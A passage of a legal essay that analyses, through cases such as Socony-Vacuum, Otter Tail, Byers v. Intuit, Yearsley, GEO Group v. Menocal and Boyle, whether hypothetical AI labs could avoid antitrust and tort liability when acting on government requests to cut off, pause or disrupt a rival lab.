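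On May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court struck down the code-making power in *Schechter Poultry*. The oil companies met and decided to continue. In December 1936 a grand jury in Wisconsin indicted 27 companies and 56 people for conspiring to raise gasoline prices. The trial jury convicted 16 companies and 30 people, though the judge later threw out many of the verdicts. Twelve companies and five individuals, including Arnott, were still in the case when it reached the Supreme Court. The fines were $5,000 for each company and $1,000 for each individual.

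### Why official encouragement was no defence

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court restored price-fixing convictions that an appeals court had set aside. It held that agreements to fix prices are illegal *per se*, even if the companies control only part of the market and are trying to solve a real problem.

The companies could not rely on the Recovery Act's exemption because they had not followed its procedure, which required a code and the President's approval. The four programmes of 1934 had gone through the official process, but the 1935 programme had not. Officials may have known about it and tacitly approved, but that did not create an exemption, and neither did the fact that the programme served the Act's general aims. Even an approved programme would have lost its protection after the Act ended in June 1935.

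The trial judge had also excluded much of the companies' evidence that federal officials encouraged and cooperated with the programme. The Supreme Court agreed with that decision because price-fixing is illegal whatever its purpose, so the companies' reasons for it were irrelevant.

The prosecutors, who served the same president as Ickes, told the jury that the "highest officials" in the government wanted a conviction. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand partly because the companies had themselves claimed government approval. A lab that relies on a friendly official at one department could still be prosecuted by another.

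The oil companies in *Socony* skipped a procedure that Congress had specified for obtaining an exemption. That is a weak basis for arguing that informal approval might be enough where Congress has specified no procedure, because without a statute officials have even less authority to grant an exemption than Ickes had. Congress has also since created a procedure for government-sponsored agreements among competitors, in section 708 of the DPA. Labs that skipped it and agreed on a pause over the phone with an official would look a lot like the oil companies.

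The problem soon returned as the country prepared for war. In 1941 the Office of Production Management, a federal defence agency, asked oil executives to form a committee on transport. According to TIME, many manufacturers who wanted to help feared Thurman Arnold, the government's chief antitrust enforcer. Attorney General Robert Jackson gave an assurance about prosecution for committees that the agency had approved. Jackson and Arnold had both signed the government's brief against the oil companies a year earlier.

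### Contracting officers cannot grant immunity

*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) resembles Alder's first act, refusing to supply Birch. Otter Tail sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own electricity systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power to them from other suppliers. The Justice Department sued under section 2 of the Sherman Act and won.

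Otter Tail based part of its defence on a contract with the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that sells power from dams. The contract restricted the supply of power to such towns over Otter Tail's lines. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, agreeing with the government's lawyers that "government contracting officers do not have the power to grant immunity".

But the Court also wrote that the validity of such contracts depends on the statutes that govern the agency. It noted that the restrictions hindered the Bureau, which had accepted them only because Otter Tail insisted. Lower courts have since disagreed about how much those details matter. If they were essential to the result, a company might avoid antitrust liability when the agency itself wanted the restriction.

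Otter Tail also argued that federal regulation of electricity left no room for antitrust law. The Court rejected that argument too, because the regulatory statute still left most dealings between utilities to their own business judgment.

### The agency's own immunity

A federal agency does not need any of these defences, because the Sherman Act applies to "persons" and the federal government is not one. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of suppressing competition and trying to create a monopoly. The Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was part of the government and so could not be liable under antitrust law. Courts have also refused to grant injunctions against federal agencies under the Act.

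If an agency tells Alder to stop dealing with Birch, Birch cannot recover antitrust damages from the agency and so has a strong incentive to seek them from Alder.

Some trial judges have let contractors share a federal agency's antitrust immunity. According to an extract published by Internet Library, one judge reasoned that the company that ran the internet's address system was immune for what it did under its agreement with federal agencies, because the agencies could have run the system themselves without antitrust liability. That rule would protect Alder for almost anything it did under a federal contract. The appeals courts that considered the rule did not adopt it.

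### When regulation displaces antitrust law

Federal regulation can displace antitrust law even though Congress never says so. This *implied antitrust immunity* protected Wall Street banks in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Investors accused the banks of conspiring over new share offerings. Among other things, the banks had allegedly made customers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court ruled that securities law blocked the antitrust suit, because the two bodies of law were clearly incompatible in this area. It considered four factors:

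1. whether a regulator has legal authority to supervise the activity;
2. whether the regulator actually uses that authority;
3. whether applying both bodies of law risks conflicting guidance, requirements or standards of conduct;
4. whether the possible conflict affects practices that lie squarely within the area the regulatory law covers.

The banks did not have to show that anyone had told them to act as they did, and the Securities and Exchange Commission disapproved of much of the alleged conduct. The Court worried that permitted cooperation among banks looks very similar to forbidden cooperation. It feared that different juries might disagree about which conduct was forbidden, and that banks might then avoid cooperation that the Commission wanted.

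Frontier labs are far from meeting this test. No federal regulator has a statutory mandate to supervise how labs train models or choose their customers. Executive Order 14409 cannot supply one, because its framework is voluntary. Export controls come closer to meeting the test. The Commerce Department has authority over exports and used it against Anthropic's models in June. An antitrust complaint that Alder had refused to supply a model abroad without a licence would obviously conflict with export law. But those controls don't govern competition between two American labs for American customers.

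That could change if Congress created a frontier AI regulator. Under the reasoning in *Credit Suisse*, labs might then escape some antitrust suits even over conduct the regulator disliked. Congress could prevent this by stating that antitrust law still applies, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

### When an agency leaves a company no choice

Courts have also protected companies from antitrust liability for particular acts that a federal agency required. Two of the main cases concern Network Solutions, which from 1993 registered internet addresses ending in .com, .org and .net under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. It also controlled the master file that lets computers find each ending. A competitor could create a new ending, but most internet users could not reach addresses that used it unless Network Solutions added the ending to the file.

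In *Thomas v. Network Solutions*, customers who had paid $100 to register an address for two years alleged that the company had abused a monopoly by keeping competitors' endings out of the file. The agreement made Network Solutions the only registrar for its endings, but the appeals court did not identify any term requiring it to exclude others. According to the complaint, the agency's only oversight was to receive periodic reports.

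The trial judge gave Network Solutions the same immunity as the agency. Randolph doubted this, since a contractor may be free to perform a contract in several ways, only one of which harms competition. The court left the question open and dismissed the claim because the customers' legal theory required them to be competitors of Network Solutions, and they were not.

The same case shows that Congress can do much more than a contracting officer. The company set aside 30% of each fee for the agency, and the trial judge had ruled that this portion was an unauthorised tax. Within weeks Congress passed a law retroactively ratifying the charge, and the appeals court upheld that law.

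Name.Space, an actual competitor, brought the second case. It offered about 530 new endings, such as ".forpresident", and in March 1997 it asked Network Solutions to add them. Network Solutions consulted the body that coordinated internet addresses, which said it had no authority over the matter. Network Solutions then asked the National Science Foundation for permission to accept applications for new endings. The agency refused and asked the company not to add any while the government worked out its policy. In October 1998 an amendment to the agreement required Network Solutions to get written direction from the Commerce Department before changing the file.

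Judge Katzmann (2000) held in *Name.Space, Inc. v. Network Solutions, Inc.* that the company was immune for refusing to add the endings. The agreement left it only one option, so it had no discretion to abuse, and by refusing it gave up application fees it might have earned. The court distinguished *Otter Tail*, where the company had insisted on the restriction for its own benefit and the restriction had harmed the agency.

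The court deliberately kept its ruling narrow, rejecting any general immunity for government contractors and taking no position on anything else Network Solutions had done or might do. Name.Space had also agreed not to dispute the agency's statutory authority to make the agreement, so the court did not have to decide whether an unauthorised instruction would have protected Network Solutions.

### The tax software agreement

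*Byers v. Intuit* (3d Cir. 2010) involved an agreement that limited output. In 1998 Congress told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to encourage electronic tax filing and to cooperate with private companies. In 2002 a group of tax software companies agreed with the IRS to offer free filing to at least 60% of taxpayers. A new agreement in 2005 limited the free service to the 70% of taxpayers with the lowest incomes and barred any single company from offering it to more than 50% of taxpayers.

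Customers sued, arguing that competitors had agreed to restrict free filing so that they could charge more people. The trial judge agreed that the ceilings restrained competition in violation of the Sherman Act, but found the companies immune. On appeal, Judge Garth (2010), in *Byers v. Intuit, Inc.*, affirmed, applying a two-part test. A company is immune for anticompetitive conduct under an agreement with a federal agency if:

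1. the agency is acting under a clearly defined policy or programme; and
2. the company acts at the agency's direction or with its consent.

The court treated *Otter Tail* as an exception that applies only if the company insisted on the restriction and the restriction hindered the agency. The customers had some evidence of both. A report by the Treasury's inspector general supported their claim that the companies had insisted on the ceilings, and the customers alleged that use of the free service fell by 23% the following year. But in a written response to the report, the IRS said that it had intended to serve only a limited group of taxpayers and that the programme had succeeded. The court treated this response as conclusive and dismissed the case before the customers could obtain evidence about the negotiations.

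In practice, this lets an agency rescue a company after the fact by saying it was satisfied with the arrangement. Under *Otter Tail*, contracting officers cannot grant immunity, so it is odd that their agency can achieve nearly the same result by approving of the contract later. An agency that made a bad deal also has an obvious reason to call it a success.

Relying on the word "consent" is also a problem because the oil companies in *Socony* could have argued that Ickes's officials consented to their programme, and they were convicted anyway. *Socony* and *Byers* are easiest to reconcile on their facts. In *Byers*, the IRS had put the ceilings in a written agreement, under a statute that directed it to work with the industry. The oil companies had no such agreement for their 1935 programme. A lab that relied on "consent" alone would need another court to read *Byers* much more broadly than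 its facts require.

Alder also could not count on choosing the most favourable court. *Name.Space* binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, while *Byers* binds those in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Birch might sue in California, or in Washington, D.C., where the appeals court has expressly left the question open.

### Lobbying for a restriction

Birch might allege that Alder asked for the government's instruction. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, companies are generally immune from antitrust liability for petitioning the government, even if they want to hurt a competitor. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a miners' union had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to raise the minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal power agency. A small mining company said the higher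 wage was meant to drive it out of business. The Court held that the small company could not recover antitrust damages for harm caused by the Secretary's decision.

If Alder persuades the Commerce Department to restrict Birch's exports, the doctrine would generally protect Alder, because the department's decision causes Birch's loss. If Alder instead persuades an official to ask it to stop supplying chips to Birch, and Alder then stops, the doctrine may protect the lobbying but not the refusal to supply. Otherwise a company could immunise its own boycott by inviting an official to request it.

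A company that lies to officials may also lose the protection. Gupta Wessler's *Merck Petition for Rehearing* (2024), filed for the losing side in a dispute over Merck's statements to the government, argued that the Third Circuit was alone in protecting companies that defraud the government. The losing side had an incentive to call the decision an outlier, but Alder could still be taking a legal risk if it invented a security flaw in Birch's models to get them restricted.

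### Is obeying a mandate a conspiracy?

Act 2, Alder's agreement with other labs to stop training, would be much safer under antitrust law if Congress ordered the pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argued that a private pause needs firm commitments, ways for labs to check on each other and consequences for cheating to work, but that those features also prove the labs have an agreement. If a statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, he wrote, compliance would be "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors".

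This is right for a statute that dictates the pause, and the rent-control ruling in *Fisher v. Berkeley* supports it. A later, more specific Act of Congress would also override the Sherman Act wherever a company could not obey both.

The argument for immunity gets weaker as the statute leaves more decisions to the labs. Suppose Congress required a pause "on terms that the developers shall agree". The labs would then have to negotiate its length and decide which training runs to exempt, and a plaintiff could attack those choices as the labs' own. To protect the labs, Congress would need to give them an express exemption or have an official set the terms. The argument is also weaker for steps the statute does not require, such as stopping the release of models already trained when the law only halts training above a certain size.

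Felstead was writing about a statute, but an AI lab may be more likely to receive an executive order or a letter from a department. Some of those orders and letters will be legally doubtful. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

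If five labs each received a similar order to stop training and a court struck down the orders two months later, I think Felstead's conclusion would still mostly hold for those two months.

Whether the labs made an agreement depends on what they did, so the order's invalidity would not turn separate obedience into a conspiracy. A shared belief that they had to obey would explain why they all stopped. The labs would lose that explanation if they had called each other, concluded that the order was probably void and decided together to follow it anyway. They would also lose it if they stayed paused together after the court's ruling, much as the oil companies carried on after *Schechter*.

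An invalid order is a bigger problem under section 2, where Alder would need immunity for its own conduct. The cases give little guidance on unlawful orders. Name.Space had conceded the agency's authority, and in *Byers* the court found that a statute clearly authorised the IRS to make the agreement. Katzmann quoted an earlier decision reasoning that Congress could not have meant to make a company follow federal directives at the risk of antitrust liability. That reasoning depends on Congress having authorised the directive, so it does not obviously cover a directive that exceeds the official's statutory authority.

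It would be harsh to make a company pay treble damages for obeying an order when it would have been penalized for disobeying. A court would probably protect Alder for obeying a written order that cited a real statute, carried penalties and looked valid, at least until a judge blocked the order. Alder's position would be much worse if the order cited no statute, or if Alder's lawyers had advised that the order was void and Alder complied because it wanted Birch gone.

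### Refusing to supply Birch

Suppose a Commerce Department official phones Alder and asks it to stop selling chips to Birch. Alder is free to say no, so under *Socony* and *Name.Space* the request gives it no immunity. If Alder acts alone, its best protection is the rule from *Trinko* that a company may usually choose its customers. That rule would apply even if the official had never called.

The request might still be useful as evidence. Under *Aspen Skiing*, Birch would try to show that Alder gave up profitable sales to weaken a competitor. Alder could answer that it stopped selling because the government raised a security concern. The judge in *Socony* could exclude that kind of evidence because price-fixing is illegal whatever its purpose, but a company's reasons matter more in a section 2 case. Alder would want the request in writing, since an official may later remember the call differently.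 If the official phones three chip suppliers and they discuss their answers with each other, Birch can allege a group boycott, and Alder's position is much closer to that of the oil companies in *Socony*.

A contract term can do more, depending on its wording. Take three versions:

- *"Alder shall not supply chips to Birch before June 30."* This leaves Alder no choice. If the agency had statutory authority and was carrying out a defined programme, Alder could rely on *Name.Space* for that refusal until that date.
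- *"Alder shall give priority to trusted customers."* Alder decides whom to trust and how much priority to give them. If it cuts Birch off completely, the concern about discretion in *Thomas* applies directly.
- *"Alder shall not supply chips to any competing lab"*, a clause that Alder's own negotiators demanded. This looks like *Otter Tail*. Under *Byers*, Birch would also have to show that the clause hindered the agency, and the agency could undermine that claim by announcing that it was satisfied.

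The drafting history therefore matters. An email in which Alder's head of sales proposes the ban would badly damage Alder's case, while a letter objecting to the ban would help it. The Yearsley defence, a separate protection for federal contractors, has its own requirements.

A binding order puts Alder in the strongest position. If the Commerce Department lawfully forbids it to supply Birch, Alder has only one legal option, as Network Solutions did. A state antitrust claim against Alder for obeying would probably fail too, because a valid federal order overrides conflicting state law. But officials could issue such an order only if a statute covered the transaction. The June letter to Anthropic restricted foreign access, so a similar letter would not stop Alder from selling chips to an American company for use by American staff in the United States.

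The order would protect Alder only for actions it required. If the order covered Alder's newest model and Alder also cut off Birch's chips, Birch could sue over the chips. If Alder disabled the model for everyone because it could not identify the restricted users, it would have to prove that it had no workable alternative, perhaps with testimony from its engineers. If the controls ended after 18 days, as Anthropic's did, Alder could not use them to justify refusing Birch on day 19.

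## The Yearsley defence: doing what the government validly authorised

Birch could also sue Alder for breaking contracts or damaging computers, and the antitrust cases would not help Alder against those claims. A more general defence, from the 1940 Yearsley case about a Nebraska farm, protects federal contractors that did what the government validly authorised and directed. Lawyers often call it "derivative sovereign immunity", but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it is not an immunity.

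### The dikes on the Missouri

Lawrence and George Yearsley owned two-thirds of a 250-acre farm beside the Missouri River, according to the appeals court's opinion on vLex. The W.A. Ross Construction Company built dikes in the river under a federal contract to improve navigation. The dikes diverted the current towards the Nebraska bank, and the river washed away about 95 acres of the brothers' land. The company's paddle-wheel boats sped up the erosion. The brothers sued the company and won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the judgment.

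In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court agreed that the company owed the brothers nothing. Congress had approved the river work in a 1927 statute, and nobody disputed that the government had authorised and directed what the company did. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the will of Congress if the work was within Congress's constitutional power. That leaves two situations in which a contractor can be liable:

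1. the government did not validly confer the authority; or
2. the contractor exceeded it.

The company did not lose its defence by using the paddle wheels. The appeals court had found no evidence that the wheels did more than "hasten the inevitable".

Hughes also pointed out that the brothers had another remedy. If the government had taken their land, they could claim compensation from it in the Court of Claims. Birch could try the same if officials had its servers destroyed, but would have much more trouble recovering profits lost because a supplier stopped selling to it. A judge who knew that Birch had nobody else to sue might read Alder's authority narrowly.

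### Following instructions exactly

The marketing company Campbell-Ewald ran a recruiting campaign for the US Navy. Courthouse News reported that Campbell-Ewald hired another firm, Mindmatics, to text people aged 18 to 24 who had agreed to receive the messages. Jose Gomez, who was nearly 40, received a text and said he had never agreed to it. He sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law that restricts automated calls and texts to mobile phones. The trial judge ruled for Campbell-Ewald because it was working for the Navy, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

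In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court sided with Gomez. SCOTUSblog's *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Gomez* summarises the holding: a contractor has no immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. A Navy representative had testified that the Navy did not authorise messages to people who had not opted in. The Court denied Campbell-Ewald immunity even though a subcontractor had sent the text message.

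That left open what happens when a contractor follows instructions that may themselves break a federal statute. Judge Floyd (2018) addressed such a case for the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, in *Cunningham v. General Dynamics Information Technology, Inc.* The agency that runs HealthCare.gov had sent General Dynamics about 2.65 million phone numbers to call over five days, divided into seven lists, each with a date and a script. The company called Craig Cunningham on the assigned day and left the agency's recorded message word for word. Cunningham lost his suit, which he brought under the same statute as Gomez.

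Cunningham's best argument was that General Dynamics, by not getting people's consent, had broken a contract clause about complying with the law. Floyd rejected this because the agency had chosen the numbers, and its representative testified that the agency did not expect the company to obtain consent. In both cases, the contractor's defence depended heavily on an official's later account of what the agency had wanted.

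Floyd also held that the agency had validly conferred the authority, even if the calls were illegal. Congress had told the agency to keep applicants informed, and the agency could hire a company to do it. He reasoned that the defence would be useless if an alleged violation were enough to defeat it. This approach is generous because it requires Congress to have authorised only the task, not the alleged violation.

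### Cleaning the detention centre

GEO Group runs a private detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Alejandro Menocal spent about three months there in 2014 and then sued on behalf of its detainees over two policies:

- The *Sanitation Policy* made detainees clean the common areas without pay. According to the Federalist Society, those who refused first lost television and phone privileges. The punishment could rise to 72 hours in solitary confinement.
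- The *Voluntary Work Program* paid detainees $1 a day for other jobs, such as preparing food and doing laundry.

Both policies reduced GEO's labour costs. Menocal claimed that the first violated a federal ban on forced labour and that the second unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law.

GEO replied that ICE had authorised and directed both policies. The trial judge read the contract and found no instruction in it to adopt them. GEO had developed the rules itself and had "far exceeded its contractual obligations". The judge therefore rejected the *Yearsley* defence and said the case needed a trial.

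GEO appealed immediately. Federal defendants usually have to wait for a final judgment before appealing, but courts make an exception for rulings that an appeals court could not effectively review later. A ruling that denies a right not to be tried qualifies, because the right is lost once the trial takes place. GEO argued that *Yearsley* gave it such a right. On February 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* gives no such right.

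Justice Kagan, joined in full by six other justices, argued that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability rather than an immunity. An immunity protects a defendant whether or not it broke the law, but *Yearsley* protects a contractor only when the government's authorisation was lawful and the contractor kept within it. A contractor that relies on *Yearsley* is therefore arguing that it acted lawfully. If a trial judge wrongly rejects that defence, an appeals court can correct the error after the trial by reversing the judgment.

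Kagan also relied on older cases holding that the government's immunity does not pass to those who work for it. In *Hopkins v. Clemson* (1911), a state college that had flooded a farmer's land could not share South Carolina's immunity from suit. But it could defend itself by showing that it had lawful authority for what it did.

All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait to appeal. Justice Thomas accepted Kagan's reading of *Yearsley* but objected to applying the judge-made exception to any new kind of ruling, because Congress had set up a rulemaking process for that. Justice Alito thought Kagan's test was too simple. He pointed out that government officers often win *qualified immunity* by showing that they did not break the law, and courts still let them appeal immediately. He would have asked whether waiting endangered an important public interest, and he concluded that it did not,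 partly because contractors can often claim qualified immunity themselves.

That reasoning is weaker for a company like Alder. Alito acknowledged in a footnote that the Court has never decided whether a corporation can claim qualified immunity. He wrote that the argument for immediate appeals would be stronger if corporations could never claim it. But no other justice joined his opinion, so Alder would be unwise to rely on it.

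The federal government supported the detainees, even though GEO was running the centre for a federal agency. It filed a brief and sent a lawyer to argue that *Yearsley* is only a defence. It did not argue that GEO's policies were illegal. But as in *Socony*, the company had worked with one part of the government and did not get the support of another.

### What it costs to wait

Menocal sued in 2014. The trial judge rejected GEO's defence in 2022, the appeals court dismissed GEO's appeal in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. After more than eleven years, the case still had not gone to trial. GEO's attempt to appeal early caused more than three years of that delay.

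An example with made-up numbers shows what Alder loses. Suppose Birch claims $600 million and the trial judge rejects Alder's *Yearsley* defence. Birch has a 50% chance of winning at trial, and Alder has a 60% chance of persuading an appeals court to accept the defence. Evidence-gathering and trial would cost Alder $40 million, and an appeal would cost $2 million.

If Alder has to wait, it pays damages only if it loses both the trial and the appeal:

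$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times \$600\text{ million} = \$120\text{ million}$$

Alder also expects to spend $41 million on lawyers: $40 million for the trial and a 50% chance of a $2 million appeal. If it could appeal first, its expected damages would still be $120 million, because it would still pay only if it lost both stages. But its expected legal costs would fall to $18 million: $2 million for the appeal and a 40% chance of a $40 million trial.

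So waiting does not necessarily change Alder's chance of paying damages, but in this example it adds $23 million to the cost of getting an answer and delays that answer by years. If Alder loses at trial, it may also have to post a large bond to stop Birch from collecting during the appeal. Birch could use these costs as leverage in settlement talks.

Alder still has some ways to get an early decision. It can win without a trial if the judge accepts the defence, as the judge did for General Dynamics after 75 days of limited evidence-gathering. If the judge rejects the defence, Alder can ask for permission to appeal under 28 U.S.C. 1292(b), but both the trial judge and the appeals court have to agree. The judge in GEO's case saw no reason to give that permission. Alder can also appeal immediately if the judge issues an injunction, such as an order to restore Birch's access to a model.

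### Choosing a federal court

Another federal rule lets some contractors move a case out of state court. Under 28 U.S.C. 1442, known as *federal officer removal*, a company can transfer a state-court case to federal court if:

1. it was "acting under" a federal officer;
2. the case is "for or relating to" an act done under the officer's authority; and
3. it has a plausible federal defence, such as *Yearsley*.

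The removal rule dates from 1833, after South Carolina began prosecuting federal customs officials for doing their jobs. Removal gives a defendant a federal judge and often a jury from a wider area, but it does not protect anyone from liability.

The Supreme Court interpreted the second requirement broadly in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (April 17, 2026). During the Second World War, Chevron's predecessor had a federal contract to refine aviation fuel. The US military used about 4,000 barrels of the fuel a day in 1940 and needed 636,000 by 1944. The company drilled for some of the crude oil in Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana. In 2013 the parish and others filed 42 suits in state court under a coastal protection law. They objected to wartime practices such as storing waste in earthen pits instead of steel tanks and digging canals instead of building roads.

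A federal appeals court had sent the parish's case back to state court because Chevron's contract covered refining and did not specify how to obtain the crude oil. The Supreme Court disagreed 8–0, with Justice Alito not taking part. To stay in federal court, the suit only had to be closely connected to the federal work, and it was, because Chevron had needed crude oil to make the fuel. Justice Jackson would have required that the federal work *caused* the disputed conduct, but she thought Chevron met that test too. The Court did not decide whether Chevron had illegally damaged the coast.

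A close connection is therefore enough for removal, but *Yearsley* requires the government to have authorised and directed the conduct itself. Chevron could easily win the dispute over which court hears its case and still lose the case. The rules on appeals also differ in an odd way. Congress lets a company appeal immediately when a judge sends an officer-removal case back to state court. Alder could appeal early about where Birch sues it, but not about the defence that might end the suit.

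Removal to federal court would matter most for Birch's state-law claims, such as breach of contract, since federal antitrust claims belong there anyway. To qualify, Alder would have to be helping officials with their own work. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a cigarette company was not "acting under" federal officers merely because it complied with detailed regulations. Appeals courts later refused to let the meat company Tyson remove lawsuits over coronavirus deaths at its plants. A lab that received an export-control letter like Anthropic's would probably have the same problem, while a lab under contract to an agency would not.

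### Disrupting Birch's computers

Alder would need *Yearsley* most for Act 4, the disruption of Birch's systems. Whether the defence protects Alder depends on what the instructions say and who had the power to give them.

Suppose the FBI learns that hackers are running a stolen model on Birch's servers. A judge issues a valid warrant that lets the FBI use a contractor to shut down six named servers. The FBI hires Alder and gives it the six addresses, the software to use and a two-hour window. Alder shuts down those six servers and nothing else. Its defence is about as strong as it can be, because it followed a list and a timetable, much as General Dynamics did, and a court approved the operation. If Birch loses work that was running on the servers, that loss resembles the Yearsleys' erosion, because it follows unavoidably from what the government ordered.

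The defence would not protect Alder if an engineer mistyped an address and shut down a seventh server. In *Brady v. Roosevelt Steamship Co.* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Yearsley* to a contractor's alleged negligence. The defence also would not protect Alder if it copied Birch's code while it had access.

Now suppose the FBI writes only, "Take appropriate steps to stop the stolen model," and Alder decides to wipe an entire data centre. Alder's position is close to GEO's, because the agency set a goal and the company chose the harmful way to reach it. Floyd quoted an earlier ruling that a contractor is not protected merely for staying within the "thematic umbrella" of the work.

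Some discretion has to be acceptable, since no instruction can specify every keystroke. The contractor the Yearsleys sued apparently used its paddle wheels to keep a channel open, and the Court did not hold it liable for that. But the government had already decided on the dikes that would destroy the land. By the same reasoning, the government should decide which of Birch's servers Alder takes down. Alder could respond to the vague message with a plan that names the servers and the method, then wait for an official with authority to approve it. An order to carry out the plan would be better than approval, because Birch could argue that an official who only approved the plan had permitted Alder's idea without directing it.

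Detailed instructions do not protect a company if the agency had no power to give them. Suppose the Commerce Secretary signs a letter ordering Alder to disable Birch's main training cluster by midnight, citing a statute that covers only exports. Alder follows the order exactly, but the defence fails because the government never validly conferred the authority.

Alder might stress Hughes's words about the constitutional power of Congress and argue that Congress *could* have authorised the attack. That argument should lose because, under Floyd's definition, Congress must actually have authorised the agency to perform the task and to delegate it. Alder might then describe the task more generally, as "protecting national security". Floyd's generous approach gives that argument some support, but Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* does not protect a contractor acting under an illegal authorisation. Most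 judges would want to see a law that let the Commerce Department disable an American company's computers.

*Yearsley* has no stated exception for honest mistakes about an agency's powers. An official who made a reasonable mistake might have qualified immunity from some claims, but Alder, as a corporation, might have no similar protection. Alder's lawyers therefore need to read the statute before its engineers access Birch's systems, especially since criminal charges are also possible. If officials say that the legal basis is secret and Alder goes ahead, it risks the company on their being right.

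### Answering an antitrust claim

*Yearsley* can in principle defeat a federal antitrust claim. Floyd found nothing in the decision that limits it to state law, and the Supreme Court considered it as a defence to a federal statutory claim in *Campbell-Ewald*. The government contractor defence from *Boyle*, by contrast, concerns state-law claims.

Alder would find it hard to show that the agency could validly authorise a restraint on competition. Its best argument is that the Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government, so if an agency may lawfully cut Birch off from chips, it may hire a company to do so. Kagan explained *Yearsley* in similar terms, saying that the government had the right to flood the land and had properly delegated it.

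Birch would reply that contracting officers cannot grant antitrust immunity, as the Court held in *Otter Tail*, and that after *GEO* a contractor cannot claim the government's legal protection. *GEO* was about immunity from suit, not about whom a statute covers, so it does not settle the question. Still, Birch has the better argument unless Congress has given the agency power to restrict that kind of supply. *GEO* also makes it harder to defend the trial judge's decision in *Thomas v. Network Solutions* to give a contractor the same antitrust immunity as its agency.

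If the agency has that power, and its contract forbids Alder from supplying Birch before June 30, *Yearsley* and *Name.Space* support the same result. *Yearsley* would then be useful mainly because it could also be a defence to Birch's state-law claims over the same refusal.

The Yearsley defence would give the labs much less protection for act 2, the agreement to stop training, because any terms they negotiated among themselves would be their own choices, as GEO's cleaning rules were.

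## The government contractor defence: building what the government specified

A lab can damage a rival's computers without connecting to them if it sells the government a tool that does the damage. The *Yearsley* defence concerns work a contractor does on the government's authority. A later rule, the government contractor defence, mainly concerns things a contractor builds. It stops injured people from suing under state law over some designs that federal officials approved. The U.S. Supreme Court created it in 1988, in a case about a helicopter's escape hatch.

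### The hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, under Virginia tort law. He argued that Sikorsky had improperly repaired the flight controls and poorly designed the copilot's emergency exit. The hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was submerged, and other equipment obstructed the handle.

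The jury awarded $725,000 without specifying which argument it accepted. An appeals court reversed, finding too little evidence that Sikorsky's repair work, rather than the Navy's, had caused the malfunction, and holding that federal law protected Sikorsky from the claim about the hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court agreed 5–4 that federal law could provide such a defence, even though no statute established one.

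### Deriving a defence without a statute

State law normally applies to a private company unless Congress has displaced it or the company cannot obey both state and federal law. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, relied on an exception under which judges can displace state law themselves in a few areas involving "uniquely federal interests". These areas include the government's rights under its own contracts and the liability of federal officials for doing their jobs. Scalia thought a suit over equipment built for the government came close to both.

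He also pointed to the effect on prices. Suppose ten families each won $725,000 over an order of 50 helicopters. Sikorsky would owe $7.25 million. If it had expected this, it would have added $145,000 to the price of each helicopter, or it might have refused to build the design.

A federal interest was not enough by itself, because there also had to be a "significant conflict" between federal policy and the duty that state law imposed. Scalia gave two examples where there would usually be none:

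- The government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. State law requires a safety feature. The manufacturer can include the feature and still deliver what it promised.
- An official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards. Nobody in government chose that feature, so the government has no significant interest in it.

Scalia turned to the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 to find the conflict in Boyle's case. The Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under local law, with several exceptions. One covers any "discretionary function", which in practice means a policy judgment that the law leaves to officials. The exception applies even if officials abuse their discretion.

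Choosing a design for military equipment is such a judgment, Scalia reasoned, because officials have to trade safety against effectiveness in combat. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, juries would second-guess the same judgment and the government would pay for it through higher prices. State law therefore has to give way, but only where officials actually considered the design. The Court held that state law cannot impose liability for a design defect in military equipment if:

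1. federal officials approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the product matched those specifications; and
3. the manufacturer told officials about any dangers that it knew of and they did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government official considered the design feature. Without the third, a manufacturer would have a reason to keep quiet about dangers, since it might lose the contract by warning of them.

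A contractor can use the defence even if it did most of the design work. Boyle's father proposed a stricter rule, under which a company that had helped substantially with the design would have to warn officials of the risks and tell them about safer alternatives it could reasonably have known about. Scalia rejected it because it would discourage companies from helping with design. Alder could therefore draft the specifications itself and still use the defence, provided officials properly approved them.

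The jury decides whether the facts meet the three conditions, unless no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The Court sent the case back rather than ruling for Sikorsky because it was unclear whether the appeals court had applied that standard. A lab using this defence may therefore have to go through a trial, as it might with *Yearsley* after *GEO Group*.

### The objection that Congress had declined

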